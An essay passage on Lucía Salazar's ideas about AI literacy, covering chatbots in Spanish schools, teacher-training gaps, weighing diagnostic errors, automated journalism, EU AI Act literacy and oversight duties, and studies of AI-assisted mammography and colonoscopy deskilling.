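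Salazar's position fits the rectors' well, but she has no known view on whether teachers should still set homework that a chatbot can do, how universities should examine students, whether schools should ban chatbots, or from what age children should use them. Her principles don't settle these questions. Her view that "AI is not for everything" could justify keeping it out of primary schools altogether, while her belief that everyone must learn about it could justify starting there. Education authorities have had to be more specific. The Basque government's guide for schools has separate sections on primary and secondary pupils and another on using AI for homework.

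There is a good case for keeping younger pupils away from chatbots. CATEDU (2026), the educational technology centre of the Aragon region, cites UNESCO's view that most generative AI applications are meant mainly for adults and carry substantial risks for minors, including unsuitable content and manipulation. UNESCO therefore strongly recommends age restrictions on general-purpose AI. CATEDU also reminds teachers that children in Spain must be 14 to use online services on their own. A second-year secondary class includes both 13- and 14-year-olds, so a teacher who asks the whole class to open an account at home is asking some pupils to do something they are not allowed to do on their own.

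The Madrid region restricted pupils' individual use of screens in nursery and primary classrooms from the 2025–26 school year. The measure covers devices in general, but the reasoning also applies to chatbots. A seven-year-old is still learning to read, write and do sums, so she ought to be practising almost anything a chatbot could do for her. She also doesn't know enough to notice its mistakes.

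The best objection to relying on a school chatbot ban is that it doesn't cover tablets at home, where pupils may first use a chatbot with nobody to explain it. But a school can teach young children about AI without giving them a chatbot. They can sort pictures of cats and dogs by hand, leave out all the black cats, and see which animals their rule gets wrong. This teaches them how flawed examples produce flawed results. CATEDU recommends that teachers of any age group ask whether AI suits the learning goal and the pupils' stage, whether something less intrusive would teach the same thing, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks to pupils' rights. Teachers can use these questions to apply Salazar's "where and when" in the classroom.

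### Who teaches the teachers

Her plan depends on teachers who know enough about AI to judge all this, and Spain is not yet training many. In *Formación docente y alfabetización en inteligencia artificial*, Torres Ortiz and Buitrago Alonso (2026) examined 68 degree programmes in nursery and primary education for the 2024–25 academic year. They searched 3,620 course guides, which set out each course's content and assessment, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "generative" and "GPT".

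Only 298 guides, or 8%, mentioned AI, and 230 of those mentioned it solely in connection with assessment. Of these, 160 set conditions for its use and 70 banned it. Just 38 guides, about 1% of the total, included AI in the syllabus. Of the 3,834 courses in the teacher-training programmes, four were specifically about AI or a related subject such as algorithms, and all four were in primary education degrees.

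Public universities were stricter about AI than private ones. A third of their guides that mentioned AI did so only to ban it, compared with 8% at private universities. Private universities were also about twice as likely to include AI in the syllabus.

The few courses mostly taught how to use the tools. Torres Ortiz and Buitrago Alonso found nothing on the psychological side, which for them includes how AI affects learning, emotions, relationships and pupils' awareness of their own thinking. For Salazar, this is the most serious gap. Teachers who have learned to make worksheets with a chatbot, but not what happens to pupils who let one do their practice for them, have no way to tell a tool like GPT Base from one like GPT Tutor.

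The study may understate how much future teachers are taught about AI, because lecturers can discuss it without listing it in a guide and have probably added material since 2024–25. The sample also doesn't include CEU San Pablo University, where Salazar teaches. Still, when the subject depends on each lecturer's initiative, some future teachers won't be taught it.

The government has since adopted her goal, at least on paper. On 21 September 2026 it announced IA360, a national plan for the responsible use of AI. Besonías (2026) explains in *IA360*, a post on a Spanish blog about AI in education, that the plan's first aim for education is to give all citizens a basic knowledge of AI. Training and changes to the curriculum will be central, but when Besonías wrote, a day after the announcement, nobody knew whether AI would be a separate subject or be taught within all the others. He thinks a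 separate subject in secondary school would not be enough, because AI affects how pupils learn everything else. He also fears that schools will teach only a rudimentary use of tools while exams stay as they are.

Besonías says a growing number of teachers have been taking courses on AI over the past couple of years, but he expects the structural changes to take at least ten years. Compulsory education also lasts ten years, so a child who started primary school in September 2026 will finish it in 2036.

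## Preparing professionals, and her teaching at CEU San Pablo

Many doctors, loan officers and newspaper editors already use AI at work. Salazar and Benjamins address them in *El algoritmo y yo*, mainly in the quick guide at the end of the health chapter and in the recommendations at the end of the book.

### Start from the problem

The authors' advice to start from the problem rather than from AI also applies at work. Suppose many patients at a clinic miss their appointments. The manager could buy a program that predicts who won't turn up, then book a second patient into those slots. But if most of them forget, a text message the day before would be cheaper and would avoid double-booking.

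They also want people who develop or introduce AI to ask "should I?" instead of saying "I can". The clinic's program might correctly predict that patients who can't easily leave work miss more appointments. The clinic would then double-book those patients and make them wait longest when they did come. The manager could decide against double-booking them even if every prediction was accurate.

Salazar and Benjamins want professionals who use a system to have trained enough to judge its recommendations by solid criteria of their own. They advise against letting the system carry you along "unless you do so consciously". That exception is realistic, because a pharmacist who gets hundreds of automatic warnings a week can't think each one through, but she can decide in advance which kinds she will accept as routine and which she will always examine.

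A professional could agree with all of this and still not know which result to doubt. The health guide is more specific.

### Errors that differ in cost

A diagnostic program can miss a disease that the patient has (a false negative) or report one that she doesn't have (a false positive). Salazar and Benjamins explain that data scientists usually try to keep both low, which is right only if both do equal harm. The harms were unequal with COVID-19, because a false positive kept a healthy person and her family at home unnecessarily, while a false negative left an infected person free to infect many others.

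The paper gives no figures, but an invented example shows how much the difference matters. Many programs give each patient a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a result counts as positive. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 people and is choosing between two cutoffs. With the higher one, the program misses 10 infections and raises 20 false alarms, while with the lower one it misses only 2 infections but raises 80 false alarms.

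If every error counts the same, A is better, with 30 errors against B's 82. But if a missed infection does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, B is better, because A scores 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 and B scores 2 × 20 + 80 = 120. The settings tie when a missed infection is 7.5 times as harmful, so the hospital only needs to judge whether the harm is above or below that point.

The setting also changes how likely a positive result is to be correct. If 50 of the 1,000 people are infected, 40 of the 60 positive results under A are correct, or two in three. Under B, only 48 of 128 are correct, or three in eight. A doctor who doesn't know which setting the hospital uses can't tell a patient how worried to be about a positive result.

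Data cannot settle how much worse one error is than the other, because that is a judgement about people's lives. The book describes the false alarm as unpleasant but limited to the household, though a self-employed plumber who lost two weeks' income might have weighed it differently. Still, this trade-off is the most useful thing the book teaches professionals, because they can ask any supplier how many cases a program misses, how many false alarms it raises, and who chose the balance.

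The guide also warns about unrepresentative data. If a program is trained on records of psychological treatment in which most patients are white, it may predict that black people seldom need help, and a health service that relies on it may discriminate illegally. Adding more black patients' records might not be enough, because treatment records show who received help. If black patients found it harder to see a psychologist, the records would still understate their need.

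The authors also point out that deep-learning systems are hard to explain and make mistakes. They want both doctors and patients to be very careful about accepting a result as it stands.

### What future journalists should learn

Journalism is the profession Salazar knows best. Her article *Robots and Artificial Intelligence. New challenges of journalism* (2018), in the journal *Doxa Comunicación*, begins with an earthquake that shook Los Angeles on 17 March 2014. The first news report came out three minutes later, generated by an algorithm that the programmer Ken Schwencke created for the *Los Angeles Times*.

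Salazar bases her conclusions on a literature review and her seventeen years in PRISA's digital media. She argues that journalists must learn to work with AI as well as to report, and must keep retraining throughout their careers. Anyone who doesn't accept this "will be left out of the system", she writes. She also gives journalists the task of "translating" advances in AI into plain language for people shocked by the changes, and explaining the disadvantages as well as the advantages.

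She takes her picture of the future newsroom, where reporters work with AI and an AI editor joins the news editor, largely from the Associated Press, the American news agency. The agency was already automating company earnings reports and baseball tables, and it said this gave its staff 20% more time, which they spent on longer and deeper stories. That is an employer's account of its own project, but the division of work it describes is sensible.

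Salazar is less clear about supervision. She first writes that the Los Angeles program is "always under the supervision" of the people responsible for the newspaper, and later that it publishes earthquake news "without human intervention". A student needs to know which is true to understand who is responsible for a mistake. In June 2017, the newspaper published the program's report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925, and the US Geological Survey had sent out an alert about it by mistake. A journalist who knew that the program relied on a single automatic alert could have caught the error by phoning someone in Santa Barbara.

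Programs of that kind fill in a template with official data, so a journalist has to check the data. A language model can also invent a quotation or a court ruling, so the journalist has to check every fact in the draft. Her 2018 article came too early to deal with this. Even in the 2021 book, the journalist Alfredo Urdaci, one of the guests, could joke that mistakes in his text would prove that a person had written it.

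The available descriptions of Salazar's teaching are brief. Neither her author's note in the journal nor her European Science-Media Hub profile lists the subjects she teaches or describes her exercises or her rules on students' use of AI. In its general guidance on generative AI, Universidad CEU San Pablo commits to ethical and responsible use that respects academic integrity. It also wants users to develop their critical thinking, so that AI doesn't harm students' skills and knowledge. This guidance applies to the whole university and doesn't show what Salazar asks of her classes.

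### What employers have to do

Professionals who left university years ago depend more on their employers for AI training. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act obliged organisations that develop AI or use it professionally to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. *Article 4*, a guide from the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA, explains this original duty.

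The EU softened employers' AI literacy duty in July 2026 with a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Since 27 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required employers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Employers must still consider what their staff know, where the staff will use the system and whom it will affect. A hospital should therefore do more for its radiologists than an estate agency does for someone who drafts adverts with a chatbot.

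According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed removing employers' duty and having the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament refused, and the final text follows the Parliament's version almost word for word. In the preamble, the legislators say that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and were a particular burden on small companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. It can start from a repository Bellas mentions, which contains more than 40 initiatives by companies and public institutions.

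The amendment probably changes less than it appears to, because the Act never defined a "sufficient level". But it removes the phrase that best supported an employee who complains that a half-hour video is poor preparation for using a risky system. Neither Salazar nor OdiseIA is known to have commented on the new wording.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a well-trained bank clerk who isn't allowed to overturn a refusal has no control over the loan. The omnibus postponed this rule too, to 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

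### With the program and without it

Salazar and Benjamins expect people to stay in charge if they are trained and treat AI's output as a recommendation. Cancer screening is a good test of this because the doctors are highly trained and researchers can count what the doctors find.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading in the MASAI study* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. For the other half, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

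Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Trained people with AI therefore did better than trained people without it. The radiologists decided which women to call back for tests, but the program's score determined whether a second radiologist would look at the image. Leaving that decision to the program doesn't seem to have done any harm, which suggests that people can safely delegate some decisions if someone has tested the arrangement first.

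In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors detected adenomas without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI helps doctors spot them. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction of AI, but only 22.4% of those after.

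The uncertainty range for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, so the true loss could be small or large. Differences in the patients' age and sex didn't explain the drop. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

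The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the study was observational and covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. Something else, such as the doctors' workload, could have changed at the same time. There is also evidence on the other side. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal".

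The Swedish and Polish results are compatible, because the Swedish radiologists had the program's help and the Polish doctors worked without it. A hospital might find more cancers while its software works and fewer when it fails. But neither result shows how often doctors rejected a wrong suggestion, and the advice to treat AI's output as a recommendation depends on their ability to do that. The research in Oficina C's report gives reason to doubt this ability, because people in it kept trusting a mistaken algorithm.

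If AI did cause the Polish drop, courses alone may not prevent this kind of decline. These doctors were experts in their field, and a lesson on how the program worked would not have given them the practice they were missing. The authors' advice to keep exercising the mind fits the problem better. Experts cited by The Decoder say hospitals should monitor doctors' performance and have them work regularly without AI. Working without it could harm a patient whose adenoma the program would have caught, so it might be better for doctors to do some of this practice on recorded examinations.

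### Responsibility for a system nobody can inspect

Salazar and Benjamins assign final responsibility to the user, with "ALWAYS" in capitals, which is hard on someone who can't see inside the system. A radiologist usually doesn't know which images a program learned from, and she probably chose neither the software nor its settings. People will ask why she ignored the program's warning if she overrules it and misses a cancer, and they can tell her it was only a recommendation if she follows it and is wrong.

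The Friday chapter argues that companies and regulators have duties too. It says that companies respond in various ways when they discover that their products do harm, and places most of them on a scale between criminal organisations and charities that use AI for social good. It describes voluntary codes of ethics and the then forthcoming European regulation as progress. It also reprints parts of Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which says that organisations may profile people only where the law allows it, and must tell people clearly when they do. However, the charter is not itself binding, and a company can abandon a voluntary code whenever it likes.

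This answer is reasonable, but it contradicts the capitals. If a supplier has a duty to fix a fault it knows about, it is partly responsible for the damage. A fairer rule would hold professionals responsible for what they can check. The radiologist can examine the image herself and use the program only for its intended purpose. The manufacturer has to test whether the program works equally well for women of different ages, and the hospital has to give the radiologist enough time to disagree with it.

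The law is moving towards this kind of division. New EU rules on product liability, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective program can claim compensation from the manufacturer even if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm.

Public employees may also get help. On 26 May 2026, Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), announced that the government was sending Congress a bill on the good use and governance of AI. The bill would create an inventory of the AI systems that the state uses in administrative procedures. An official who has to sign a decision could check whether an AI system was involved in it.
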